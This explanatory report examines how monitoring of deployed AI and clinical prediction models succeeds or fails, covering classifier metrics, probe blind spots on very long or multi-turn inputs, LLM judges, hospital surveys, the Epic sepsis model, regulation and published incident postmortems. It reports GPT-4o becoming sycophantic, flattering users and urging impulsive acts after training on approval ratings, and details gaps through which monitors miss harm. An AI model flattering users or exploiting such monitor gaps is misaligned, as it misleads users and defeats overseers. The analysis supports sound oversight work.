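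The lower precision doesn't prove that the classifiers had become worse at recognising the behaviours. Precision also falls when the behaviours are rarer, and the test set was designed to include many positive cases. Sensitivity would be more informative, but the researchers could not estimate it because they checked only flagged answers, as a company does when it audits its alerts.

Unfamiliar styles of writing are one likely cause of errors. Akpinar and colleagues left role-play out of their classifiers' training data, but Replika users often role-play. A language model used as an alternative detector flagged 27% of Replika's answers for claiming a physical body, far more than the trained classifiers did. About three-quarters of these contained stage directions, such as a gesture described between asterisks. Either the trained classifiers missed real cases in an unfamiliar style, or the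 language model wrongly flagged fiction as real claims. Finding out which would take more human labels and probably a clearer definition of the harm.

A classifier's results can depend on who wrote a text as well as on its style. *ShareChat* (2025), a collection of conversations from five chatbot platforms, compared two widely used toxicity classifiers, Detoxify and OpenAI's moderation tool. Their results diverged depending on whether a user or an AI had written the text, probably because the tools suit different kinds of writing. A threshold that works for angry users' comments may therefore be wrong for an assistant's polite prose.

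Performance also varies between languages. *UbuntuGuard* (2026), a test of safety classifiers in African languages, found that every family of models scored highest in English, where the best reached an F1 of nearly 99 out of 100. It calls such English results a "deceptive ceiling". *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which presents a multilingual classifier, attributes lower scores in other languages to training that never tested the boundary between safe and unsafe in those languages, rather than to an inability to understand them. It therefore measures misses and false alarms separately, on about 29,000 pairs of prompts and answers in 17 languages.

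That test set is translated from English. It can show that a classifier fails in Hindi or Polish, but it probably shows much less about how the classifier handles dialect, slang or dangers that people discuss mainly in another language. A company with many users in one region would learn more from labelling a few hundred of those users' conversations.

### Long texts and slow accumulation

Kramár and colleagues found a much larger failure when they tested classifiers on both short and very long harmful requests. They made the long requests by adding whole collections of computer code to short ones, up to about a million tokens (words or parts of words). The classifiers were *probes*, which use the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. These probes checked users' requests rather than the model's answers, but length can cause the same problem for any classifier that averages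 over a text.

| Probe | Misses, short requests | Misses, very long requests | False alarms, very long ordinary requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple average over the text | 14% | 99% | 0.5% |
| Weighted average over the text | 10% | 88% | 0% |
| Weighted average, trained on long texts too | 9% | 1% | 1.2% |
| Highest weighted average over any short passage | 9% | 3% | 1.2% |
| Weighted-average probe, switched to use only the highest scores | 8% | 0% | 44% |

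When a probe averages its scores over a whole text, a harmful request of a few dozen words among a million harmless ones barely changes the result. Scoring short passages separately and using the highest score largely solves this. Training on long texts does too, but it made training 22 times as expensive. A miss rate means little by itself. The probe in the last row missed none of the long harmful requests, but it also flagged 44% of the long harmless ones.

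An organisation that had tested only short requests would not have known about the 88% miss rate. The failure would also have been hard to notice in use. False alarms on long texts might have prompted someone to investigate, but the probe with the weighted average raised none.

Other harms build up over a conversation. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) describes conversations in which every message stays below the alert threshold while the exchange as a whole becomes unsafe. For example, a chatbot may do a great deal of harm by agreeing with an anxious user's suspicion forty times, even though agreeing once might do none. In the tests by Kramár and colleagues, the passage-based probe missed 26% of synthetic conversations in which the harm emerged over several turns, compared with 9% of short harmful requests.

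Lowering the threshold for flagging single messages is a poor remedy because false alarms also accumulate over a conversation. If a classifier wrongly flags one harmless message in 1,000, and its errors are independent, it will flag about 9.5% of harmless conversations that contain 100 messages (1 − 0.999^100). The false alarm rate per conversation can therefore be far higher than the rate per message that a company reports.

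Classifiers can instead score messages together. *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox* (2026), a study of chat between players on a gaming platform, grouped messages into 38,856 conversations because a line that looks innocent alone may be part of an adult's attempt to groom a child. The researchers kept each conversation to 50 lines partly because language models tend to overlook information in the middle of long texts. Another approach is to count flags over time. Akpinar and colleagues found that after one of the behaviours they studied appeared in an answer, it was between 3.6 and 7.3 times as likely as usual to appear in the next answer. Repeated flags can thus distinguish a persistent pattern from a single odd remark, though nobody has yet shown which patterns predict harm to users.

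The threshold may also work poorly on new topics, because developers chose it using the conversations available at the time. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) cites evidence that small changes in how a system represents text can make a classifier's accuracy collapse while its confidence stays high. It proposes monitoring the classifier's scores for drift. This could detect a sudden change in what users discuss, but the paper's tests measured whether the monitor detected changes in scores, not losses of accuracy. If the classifier scores answers that give a dangerous dose of a new drug as harmless, those scores may look normal.

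Measured miss rates can also understate real misses when someone is trying to avoid detection.

### Language models as judges

A company can avoid much of this training by giving a general language model a written definition of the harm and asking whether an answer fits it. Such a *judge* can check for a new harm as soon as someone writes the definition. It can also cope better with unfamiliar conditions, though this depends heavily on the model used. In tests by Kramár and colleagues on very long requests, a judge based on Gemini 2.5 Flash missed only 6% of harmful cases, while one based on the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite missed 55%.

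Running a judge on every answer is expensive, so a *cascade* uses a cheap classifier to screen all answers and sends only some to the judge. Akpinar and colleagues set the classifier's threshold low enough to catch at least 90% of the positive cases in the tuning data, and required the judge to confirm each flag. In the final test, the cascade had 86% precision and 76% sensitivity, compared with 80% and 78% for the judge alone. On a sample of general chatbot conversations, it needed 97% fewer calls to the judge. The cascade reportedly flagged 1.5% of answers in that sample and the judge alone flagged 0.4%, which is puzzling because a cascade that needs the judge's confirmation should not flag more than the judge does.

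Developers usually support a judge by reporting how often it agrees with people. Akpinar and colleagues reported 92.4% agreement, with a range of 83% to 99% across the eight behaviours. This figure sounds better than the judge's sensitivity of 78%, which means it missed more than a fifth of the cases a person had marked. Agreement, like accuracy, is high partly because it includes the easy negative cases, and only 2.7% of the labels in the full collection were positive.

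The researchers also compared the judge with only one annotator, who worked from the same definitions. The comparison is good evidence that the judge applies the definitions much as that person would, but not that a psychologist would consider the flagged answers harmful. When the researchers asked the judge about each case three times, it gave the same answer every time in 87% of cases, but consistent answers can still be wrong.

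More seriously, the judge may share the errors of the model it checks. Suppose pharmacists write a test set of wrong doses and a judge catches 80% of them. In use, 40% of the assistant's wrong doses come from an outdated guideline that the judge has also learned. The judge approves all of those and catches 80% of the rest, so it catches 48% overall. The test overestimated this share because the errors the pharmacists wrote differed from the ones the assistant makes.

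Akpinar and colleagues used a different model as the judge from those that wrote the answers. This prevents a model from judging its own answers, but two models can learn the same mistake from similar training text. The judge and the first classifier in their cascade may also share errors, because the judge that confirms the classifier's flags also labelled its training data. If the judge systematically misses some form of a behaviour, the classifier will tend to miss it too. A company can find such gaps only by having people who know the subject label its own assistant's answers, then comparing their labels with those of the judge and the classifier.

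Judges may also fail to return a judgement. The researchers' main judge did not reliably return judgements about encouragement to violate someone's privacy, so they used another model for that behaviour. A monitoring system that treats a missing judgement as a pass would record any answer the judge failed to assess as safe.

### When all errors count the same

Even a measure that compares answers with experts' labels can mislead if it ignores how much harm each error would do. Researchers led by Nanyang Technological University in Singapore studied this in air traffic control, where pilots read instructions back so that controllers can catch misunderstandings. The group's earlier paper, *Safety-Oriented Evaluation of Language Understanding Systems for Air Traffic Control* (2026), explains that a wrong callsign can send a clearance to the wrong aircraft, and a wrong runway can lead an aircraft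 onto a runway without permission.

Chang, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Semantic Accuracy*, had eight language models extract the details of 500 instructions, and compared the results with labels from five controllers. A standard F1 score gave each detail equal weight. The researchers' alternative gave each detail a weight *w* based on severity ratings by 40 controllers, with 1.0 for an altitude, runway or callsign and 0.2 for the name of the controller to contact. The score for one instruction is

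exp( Σ *wᵢ* ln(*ε* + *mᵢ*) / Σ *wᵢ* ),

where *mᵢ* is 1 if the model recovered detail *i* and 0 if it did not, and *ε* is 0.00001, which keeps the logarithm defined. If the missed details carry a share *s* of the total weight, the score is almost exactly 10^(−5*s*). In an instruction with three details of equal weight, one error therefore cuts the score to about 0.02.

In one example, a model changed the flight level in a descent instruction from 240 (about 24,000 feet) to 250. An ordinary weighted average gave this output 0.68, and the new formula gave it 0.02. When the output named the wrong controller to contact, the scores were 0.92 and 0.39. Across all 500 instructions, GPT-5.4 scored 0.737 on the standard measure and 0.541 on the new one.

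The size of that gap depends partly on the constant *ε* in the formula. If *ε* were 0.01, the altitude error would score about 0.23 instead of 0.02. Chang and colleagues report that the main rankings of models stay stable when they vary *ε*. Their comparison with human judgement is better evidence for the method than the gap is. On 200 outputs, the new score correlated at 0.68 with controllers' ratings of acceptability, compared with 0.44 for the standard score.

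*AI Safety Failures Standard Metrics Miss* (Voss, 2026), a news article, reports that the group presented the work at a language-technology conference on October 24, 2026, and that outputs with a perfect semantic score of 1.0 could misstate a runway or an altitude. These must be scores for individual outputs, since no model in the paper's main results averaged above 0.773 on the standard measure. An output with the wrong altitude could get a perfect score if the measure checks only whether the output is an instruction to descend, but not if it compares exact values.

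In the paper's second task, which is closer to monitoring, models checked 1,000 readbacks, most of which contained a deliberate error, and rated the danger on a four-step scale. GPT-4o mini, an older model, correctly judged whether the readback was right in 79.4% of cases, and Qwen-Plus did so in 77.8%. But GPT-4o mini rated the danger too low in 45.9% of cases, compared with 4.9% for Qwen-Plus. Anyone choosing between the two by accuracy would have picked GPT-4o mini, even though it underrated danger about nine times as often.

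Adding rules and worked examples to GPT-4o mini's instructions cut that share from 45.9% to 4.9% but raised its accuracy only from 79.4% to 80.2%. A dashboard that tracked accuracy would have shown almost no change during this large improvement in safety, or if the improvement were later reversed. The researchers deliberately balanced the types of error, so these figures don't predict how often such mistakes would occur in real traffic.

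The method needs experts who can rank errors by severity before the test begins. For the assistant, pharmacists could give a tenfold overdose much more weight than a misspelled brand name. They would still have to decide how many minor errors are as bad as one overdose, or report severe errors separately so that they aren't obscured in an average.

### Monitors that read internal activity

Monitors called probes use information that never appears in a model's answer. Before a language model replies, it converts words into long lists of numbers called *activations* (Anthropic, *Natural Language Autoencoders*, 2026). Probes compute a score from these numbers, which costs very little because the model has already done most of the computation. Kramár and colleagues estimate that their best probes matched or outperformed language models as classifiers at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost,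 and their findings informed the probes that Google now uses in Gemini.

Developers also want monitors that inspect activations directly because a model's written reasoning may reveal less of what it is doing. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, published by Anthropic on December 3, Lindsey (2026) notes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey writes that the concern about written reasoning makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy these monitors.

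The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) states that many monitoring techniques are new and that their effectiveness and limits are poorly understood. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) warns that a good offline score is not sufficient grounds for an alarm. It cites earlier research in which a detector's AUC of 0.998 did not establish that it was identifying malicious content, since a detector can score well by picking up some other feature that differs between malicious and other content. It also cites a case in which intervening based on the output of a monitor with an AUC of 0.94 could make an AI agent succeed less often.

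One response is to use probes only as a first filter. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a system for the company's internal traffic in which probes are followed by a model that reviews cases, then automated investigations, and finally a human response. OpenAI tests the system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, and also audits current traffic. The audits matter because the recorded incidents include only those that somebody has already found.

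If a model has information that contradicts its answer, a probe of its internal activity might detect the conflict. But if the model has learned the wrong dose of a drug, its activations may look much the same as when it gives a correct dose. A monitor would then need an independent source for the right dose.

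## Surveys and field studies of monitoring in practice

The best record of how often organisations check their deployed models comes from US hospitals, which answer a yearly survey about their information technology.

### What hospitals report

Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025), in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, analysed the survey answers for the US government's health technology office. In 2024, 71% of hospitals used predictive AI connected to their electronic health records. These models estimate things like a patient's risk of being readmitted. Of those hospitals, 82% had evaluated models for accuracy, 74% had evaluated them for bias, and 79% had done "post-implementation evaluation or monitoring". But a hospital counts towards these three figures even if it checked only a few of its models.

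| Check | Any models, 2023 | Any models, 2024 | All or most models, 2023 | All or most models, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% | 82% | 63% | 71% |
| Bias | 73% | 74% | 44% | 57% |
| Evaluation or monitoring after introduction | Not asked | 79% | Not asked | 58% |

A University of Minnesota study of the 2023 survey found that 61% of hospitals evaluated accuracy and 44% evaluated bias (McDill, 2025, *New study analyzes hospitals’ use of AI-assisted predictive tools*). MedTech Dive specifies that the 61% refers to hospitals that used predictive models. The Minnesota figures almost certainly count only hospitals that evaluated all or most of their models, because they are close to the 63% and 44% in the table. Comparing the 61% with the 82% for 2024, which counts hospitals that evaluated any of their models, would therefore give a misleading rise of 21 percentage points. Among hospitals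 that evaluated all or most of their models, the share checking accuracy rose by about eight points and the share checking bias by 13, while the share of hospitals that had checked any models hardly changed.

The same confusion affects the figure for monitoring. Conteh, Kapucu and colleagues (2026), in *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, a review of 22 studies, write that only 58.1% of hospitals monitored their models after introduction in 2024. They took the number from Huang, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems*, who used the same survey. The 79% and the 58.1% both seem to be shares of hospitals that use predictive models, and seem to differ in how much monitoring a hospital must do to count. Huang and colleagues do not say that the 58.1% refers to "all or most models", but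 the accuracy and bias figures beside it, 70.7% and 56.9%, match that column of the table. About 41% of all hospitals use predictive AI and monitor all or most of their models (0.71 × 0.58).

Conteh and colleagues add that most of the hospitals that monitored their models had no continuous drift detection. The survey can't support this, because its question about evaluation did not mention drift. They also write that 61% of hospitals assessed accuracy but not bias, which is impossible if 44% of the same hospitals assessed bias.

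In 18% of hospitals, the respondent answered "don't know" when asked whether anyone had checked the models after their introduction. The respondent is whoever knows most about the hospital's information technology, typically its chief information officer. If the 79% and the 18% share a denominator, as the notes to the survey analysis suggest, only about 3% of hospitals reported no monitoring at all.

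A "yes" is also weak evidence of good monitoring. A hospital that tested a model once after installing it could truthfully report "evaluation or monitoring". The survey gives "sensitivity or specificity" as examples of accuracy. *Specificity* is the share of harmless cases that a model leaves unflagged, so a hospital that had measured only specificity could report that it had evaluated accuracy without knowing how many cases its model missed.

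Only 51% of hospitals responded in 2024. Chang and colleagues gave more weight to the kinds of hospital that responded less often, but this does not correct the bias if hospitals with poor monitoring were less likely to respond than similar hospitals with good monitoring. Resources also seem to matter, since 62% of hospitals in larger systems monitored all or most of their models, compared with 38% of independent hospitals.

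### What practitioners and reviewers report

The hospital survey does not cover how people monitor or what gets in their way. NIST's 2025 workshops brought together about 200 outside experts and specialists from more than ten federal agencies. Rao and colleagues report that participants repeatedly described a lack of trusted standards for monitoring. Some were unsure what to measure, one asked whether anyone had assessed the commercial tools, and others asked whether anyone had established performance baselines. Without a baseline, an organisation cannot decide how large a decline should trigger a review.

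One participant said that measuring and recording the uncertainty in monitoring results was "underappreciated, in fact, ignored". Another warned that an organisation without enough AI experts could end up with "blind spots and overconfidence". These remarks, and the complaint that nobody knew what to do after an anomaly, describe most of the ways monitoring can mislead. They show that these problems occur, but they can't show how common the problems are, because they are individual comments from people who chose to attend and NIST did not count how many organisations had each problem.

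Part of the difficulty in hospitals is deciding who should do the monitoring. The survey found that 74% of hospitals using predictive AI made more than one person or group accountable for evaluating it, and a quarter named four. Chang and colleagues compare this to banking, where front-line staff, risk managers and auditors each check the same models. However, *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare* (Owens, Griffen and Damaraju, 2025), which drew on interviews with 21 experts, found that health systems defined monitoring tasks poorly, performed them inconsistently and undervalued them. The survey cannot show how many of the accountable groups, if any, carry out the checks.

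Hospitals and the companies that sell them models also have to divide responsibility for monitoring. In the interview study *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology*, participants generally wanted to share it, and one objected to leaving vendors "to mark their own homework". But a hospital needs staff with the time and expertise to check a vendor's work.

Reviews of the literature find little evidence that would help these organisations choose a monitor. Naveed and colleagues found only nine sources that evaluated monitoring in live use. They found no source that covered a whole production system, from incoming data to the decisions people make with the output. Most monitoring focuses on the step where the model turns an input into an output. If the fault lies elsewhere, staff may see that results have got worse but be unable to tell why. For generative AI, the evidence consists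 mostly of vendors' claims and other material not published in academic journals.

*Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a 2026 review of medical AI in use, found that monitoring was easier to act on when hospitals had linked it to specific corrections and had people able to interpret the results. In some of the studies it covers, staff used monitoring to decide whether a model needed recalibration. In another study, monitoring that accounted for the model's effect on care could prevent harmful retraining.

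Conteh and colleagues describe an AI model for diagnosing COVID-19 that had an AUC above 0.95 on public datasets but only about 0.70 over 19 weeks of use at several hospitals, varying between 0.66 and 0.74. Monitoring that used the first of those weeks as its baseline would have shown the model to be fairly stable, despite the drop from its results on public datasets.

### A sepsis model in hundreds of hospitals

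In 2018 Epic Systems, a major supplier of electronic health records, released a model that estimates every 15 minutes how likely a patient is to develop sepsis. The model raises alerts about rare, severe events, so the measures used for monitors of AI models also apply to it, although it is itself a deployed model. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, hundreds of US hospitals were using it before anyone had evaluated it independently.

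In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published a test of a sepsis prediction model on 38,455 hospital stays, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. The model raised alerts in 6,971 stays and caught 843 of the sepsis cases, for a sensitivity of 33% and a precision of 12%. Its AUC was 0.63, where 0.5 is no better than chance.

The absence of an alert also meant little. Sepsis occurred in 6.6% of all stays and in 5.4% of stays without an alert, so a doctor who saw no alert had almost as much reason to worry as before. Many correct alerts added little either, because doctors were already treating the patient. The model identified only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, or about one for every 38 stays with an alert. Clinicians could not easily notice any of this because, as *Augmentation or erosion?* points out, they see alerts one patient at a time.

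Epic had reported a much better AUC, between 0.76 and 0.83, but it had defined sepsis differently from the Michigan researchers. In University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of them said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but relied on billing codes, which he considered imprecise and not clinically meaningful. A hospital that evaluated the model against billing codes might therefore have obtained a good score and correctly reported to the survey that it had checked accuracy.

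Later studies support the Michigan result but also show that the model's performance varies by hospital. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined three studies and found an AUC of 0.65, with very large differences between sites. University of Michigan IHPI's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions, where a missed case of sepsis may be especially dangerous.

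All these results concern the first version. In 2022 Epic released a second, which hospitals can tune on data from their past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the second version in 227,091 patient visits at four health systems. The model's AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, and it outperformed the first version at every site. In August 2025, more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the first version.

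In this study, the researchers set each site's alert threshold so that the second version would have a sensitivity of 60% at every site. The thresholds ranged from 14 at Michigan to 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta. With Emory's threshold, the same model would have caught fewer than 60% of cases at Michigan. At the chosen thresholds, precision ranged from 13% to 26%.

Even the 60% figure excludes patients who developed sepsis in the first hour without a blood count, because the model gives no reliable score that early without one. These patients made up 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the site. Counting them as misses reduces the sensitivity to about 42% at Michigan and 54% at Emory, with the other two sites in between. The study's definition of sepsis also required doctors to have ordered both a culture and antibiotics, so a case that both the model and the doctors missed did not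 count as sepsis.

A model's measured performance also depends on how researchers count alerts. They can judge a whole hospital stay, counting the model as successful if any score before the onset of sepsis exceeds the threshold, or they can judge each score separately. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, another study of the second version, did both. Judged by stay, the model had an AUC of 0.86 and a precision of 14.5%. Judged by individual score, it had an AUC of 0.62 and a precision of about 4%, or roughly 24 false alerts for each true one. The per-stay figures are useful for deciding which patients to put on a watchlist, while the per-score figures are closer to what a nurse would experience if every high score set off an alarm.

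### What the law requires

If organisations do not measure sensitivity voluntarily, regulators could require it. The European Union's AI Act has the most explicit monitoring duties of the rules that Conteh and colleagues compare. Providers of "high-risk" systems, which include most medical AI, must keep monitoring them after release and report serious incidents. Organisations that use these systems also have duties.

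The EU AI Act came into force in August 2024, but its duties start at different times. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had to track and report serious incidents since August 2025. For high-risk systems, the original text set a start date of August 2026, or August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing both dates. On either timetable, it is too early to tell whether the duties help providers find more failures.

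The Act requires providers to state a high-risk system's accuracy in its instructions and to collect data on its performance in use. It does not itself require them to measure what share of failures their monitoring catches. Incident reports do not show this share either, because the reporting deadline, generally 15 days, starts when the provider becomes aware of the incident. A provider whose monitors miss an incident has nothing to report, so a low number of reports could mean either a safe system or poor detection.

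In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) concentrates on reviewing medical devices before sale. It had authorised more than 1,451 devices with AI by the end of 2025. Its December 2024 guidance covers plans in which a developer sets out changes to a model in advance. Conteh and colleagues write that this approach emphasises continuous assessment of performance but is still in early implementation. *Development and Validation of Echocardiography Artificial Intelligence Models* lists the FDA's system for reporting device problems as a tool for surveillance after release, but this too depends on someone noticing the problem. A developer may have to show a device's sensitivity to get it authorised, but none of the US requirements that Conteh and colleagues describe obliges a developer or hospital to measure the sensitivity of its monitoring afterwards.

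A hospital could therefore meet a general duty to monitor, and truthfully report in a survey that it monitors all its models, even if its monitoring misses most failures. Surveys record whether a monitor exists, but testing whether it can detect failures requires comparing its alerts with failures identified in another way, as the Michigan researchers did when they compared Epic's alerts with patients' records.

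## Incidents in which the measurements looked normal

When a company publishes a report on a failure its checks missed, outsiders can compare those checks with a failure found by other means. Three such reports, one from OpenAI and two from Anthropic, describe seven changes that made widely used AI products worse while the companies' main measurements looked normal or nearly normal.

### An update that flattered its users

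On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, its chatbot. The update made the model noticeably more *sycophantic*, meaning it agreed with users and tried to please them too much. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI had checked the update in four ways before release. Offline evaluations, which score a model's answers to stored questions, covered subjects such as maths, coding and personality, and generally looked good. Safety evaluations could block a launch, but most concerned harm by malicious users. In an A/B test, a small number of users received the new version and seemed to like it. Expert staff also talked to the model. They did not explicitly flag sycophancy, but some were concerned about the change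 in tone, and some said that the model "felt" slightly off.

OpenAI's release process had no evaluation that tracked sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for a while and researchers there were studying related problems such as emotional reliance. The good offline scores therefore provided almost no evidence about whether the model was sycophantic.

The A/B test may have been misleading. The update had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI thinks probably made the model more agreeable. The A/B test also counted these ratings, so a model that had learned to win approval by flattery could do well on the test because of the fault the company needed to find.

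OpenAI had to weigh these positive results against the unease of a few testers, and launched the update. It later called this the wrong decision and wrote that the testers had noticed a blind spot in its other measures. That is much easier to see afterwards. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o since the previous May, and it did not say in its report how often testers had felt the same unease about an update that turned out well. Without that number, nobody can work out how often such unease points to a real problem.

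Monitoring after release worked much better. The rollout finished on Friday, April 25, and over the weekend staff watched early usage and internal signals, including user feedback. By Sunday they could see that the model was not behaving as they wanted. That night they changed its *system prompt*, the standing instructions it receives before each conversation. On Monday they began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI does not say which of the live signals was decisive, so user complaints may have been only part of the reason staff acted.

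### Three faults in the servers behind Claude

In early August 2025, some users of Anthropic's Claude models reported that the answers were getting worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces the decline to three faults in the systems that run the models.

Starting on August 5, one fault sent some requests for the model Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer texts. At first it affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On August 29, a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic among its servers made the fault more common, and in the worst hour, on August 31, it affected 16%.

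About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, during this period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. The share of users affected can be far higher than the share of requests because each user sends many. Even if only 0.8% of requests were misrouted, a person who sent 45 would have a 30% chance of at least one being misrouted if the errors were independent. In fact, follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first, so some people got one bad answer after another while others saw nothing wrong. Customers who reached Claude through Google's cloud service had almost no chance of noticing, since the fault affected fewer than 0.0004% of requests there.

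Two more faults followed in late August. A wrong setting on some servers occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or obvious syntax errors into code. The other fault was in a fast, approximate search for the most likely next tokens, which sometimes left out the most likely one. A workaround from December 2024 had hidden this problem until engineers removed the workaround, believing they had fixed the underlying cause. The same request could then succeed once and fail the next time, and the fault could appear or disappear when engineers turned on their debugging tools.

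Anthropic normally relied on benchmarks, safety evaluations, performance statistics and spot checks by engineers, and it released changes to a small group before everyone else. The evaluations did not detect the decline, partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. A coding test that records only whether the final program works will pass a model that makes an error and then repairs it, although a user may have lost time and patience. Where the evaluations ran also mattered. A test whose requests all reach the right servers cannot detect that some customers' requests are going to the wrong ones, however long it runs.

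The early complaints were hard to distinguish from usual variation in feedback, and Anthropic began to investigate only in late August, when they became more frequent and persistent. Complaints jumped on August 29, the day of the traffic change, but staff did not immediately connect the two. Anthropic later wrote that it had relied too much on noisy evaluations.

Privacy rules slowed the diagnosis further. Anthropic limits when and how its engineers can read conversations, especially those users have not submitted as feedback. This protects users, but it also kept engineers from examining the conversations they needed to reproduce the faults. Detailed complaints could therefore help engineers diagnose the faults as well as alert them to a problem. Anthropic thanked users in its public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), for detailed reports that had helped it identify and isolate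 the faults.

### Three changes to a coding tool

About six months later, users complained that Claude Code had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on April 23, 2026, again found three causes, this time in the product built around the models.

On March 4, Anthropic lowered the tool's default reasoning effort from high to medium, because at the high setting the model sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. Its tests had shown that medium effort made the model slightly less intelligent and delays much shorter, but the company underestimated how much users would mind the loss of intelligence. It responded to complaints by making the setting more visible, but most users kept the medium default. A chart of users' settings could easily have been mistaken for evidence that they were content. After more complaints, Anthropic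 reversed the change on April 7.

The next change, on March 26, was meant to save users money when they returned to a session after more than an hour. The tool was supposed to delete the model's older reasoning once, but a bug made it do so again at every later turn. Claude kept working with less and less record of why it had made its earlier decisions, and users noticed that it was forgetful, repeated itself and made odd choices.

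The faulty code had passed several human and automated reviews, unit tests (which check small pieces of a program), end-to-end tests, automated verification and use by staff. The bug appeared only in sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. One, a change in how the tool displayed reasoning, suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so staff missed it even when they tested the public version. Finding and confirming the cause took more than a week.

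On April 16, Anthropic added a system prompt instruction that limited Claude to 25 words between actions and, for most tasks, 100 words in its final answer. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no decline on the evaluations the company chose to run. During a later investigation, engineers removed lines of the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction on April 20.

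A drop of this size is difficult to measure. Suppose a model solves 80% of the tasks in an evaluation and a change lowers this to 77%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the drop, with a 5% chance of a false alarm, engineers would need about 2,300 tasks for each version, or somewhat fewer if they gave both versions the same tasks. In a large set of evaluations, one may also fall by 3% by chance. Chance is a less likely explanation here because both models showed the drop, but Anthropic did not publish the number of tasks or the margin of error.

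The three changes affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a broad, inconsistent decline. At first, neither Anthropic's evaluations nor its staff's use of the tool reproduced the problems. InfoQ (2026), a software news site, links this to staff using different versions of the tool. That explanation is incomplete, because the deletion bug was mostly invisible in the public version too.

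Fortune (2026) reported that some customers had cancelled their subscriptions, that some felt "gaslit" by the company's responses, and that an AI executive at the chip maker AMD had called the tool unusable for complex engineering. The table lists all seven changes.

| Change or fault | Start and reversal | What the company's checks showed | What revealed the problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o sycophancy | April 24 to 29, 2025 (5 days) | Good offline scores and A/B results; some testers uneasy | Live usage, internal signals and user feedback |
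| Requests sent to the wrong servers | August 5 to September 4, 2025 (30 days) | Evaluations missed the decline | User reports |
| Stray characters and broken code | August 25 to September 2, 2025 (8 days) | Evaluations missed the decline | User reports |
| Likeliest token left out | Late August to September 4 or 12, 2025, depending on the model | Evaluations missed the decline | Anthropic noticed it in one model; user reports pointed to another |
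| Lower reasoning effort | March 4 to April 7, 2026 (34 days) | Slightly lower intelligence, much shorter delays | User complaints |
| Repeated deletion of reasoning | March 26 to April 10, 2026 (15 days) | Passed code reviews, tests and staff use | User reports, then more than a week of investigation |
| Limit on answer length | April 16 to 20, 2026 (4 days) | No decline in weeks of testing | A broader evaluation, run because of complaints |

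### How far to trust complaints

In most of these cases, users or expert testers noticed a problem while the summary measures looked fine. The measures had familiar weaknesses, such as averages that dilute a fault affecting few people and scores that don't account for how much an error matters. Published incidents overrepresent the faults that tests miss and users notice, because a fault caught before release usually causes no incident and a fault nobody notices is never reported. These cases therefore don't show that complaints generally detect faults better than tests do.

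In *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025) examined incidents at Microsoft between June 2020 and February 2024. People, including engineers and customers, reported 38.3% of the incidents in generative AI services, compared with 13.7% in other cloud services. Automated monitors found the rest. Chen and colleagues partly attribute the difference to monitors that Microsoft had adapted from other kinds of service. One monitor in the study raised an alert when more than 4% of calls failed within an hour, which would not reveal bad answers. Users often reported the incidents in which a model produced poor or wrong output.

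These figures come from one company and end in early 2024, when nearly half of the AI services were still in development or preview. They cover only recorded incidents, so they do not measure the share of all incidents detected by people or by monitors.

Many complaints are mistaken, and a company would waste a lot of time investigating every one. Suppose a service normally receives 1,000 complaints a day, and one in 100 people who get a worse answer complains. A fault that affects 8,000 people adds 80 complaints. Chance alone moves the daily total by about 32, and a product launch or a news story can move it much more, so nobody could be sure from the total that anything was wrong. If the fault spreads to 160,000 people, it adds 1,600 complaints, which is easy to notice.

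Sorting complaints by content can reveal a fault much earlier than counting them. Users often complain that "Claude seems worse today", whether or not the model has a fault. They rarely complain that an English answer contained a Thai word, so five such complaints in a day would justify an investigation even if the total number of complaints had not changed.

In October 2025, OpenAI investigated a growing number of vague user complaints that Codex, its coding tool, was performing worse. Neither the staff's own experience nor the main product statistics had shown a problem. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes how a team spent a week proposing possible causes and checking them one by one. The team found no single large fault that would explain a steady decline.

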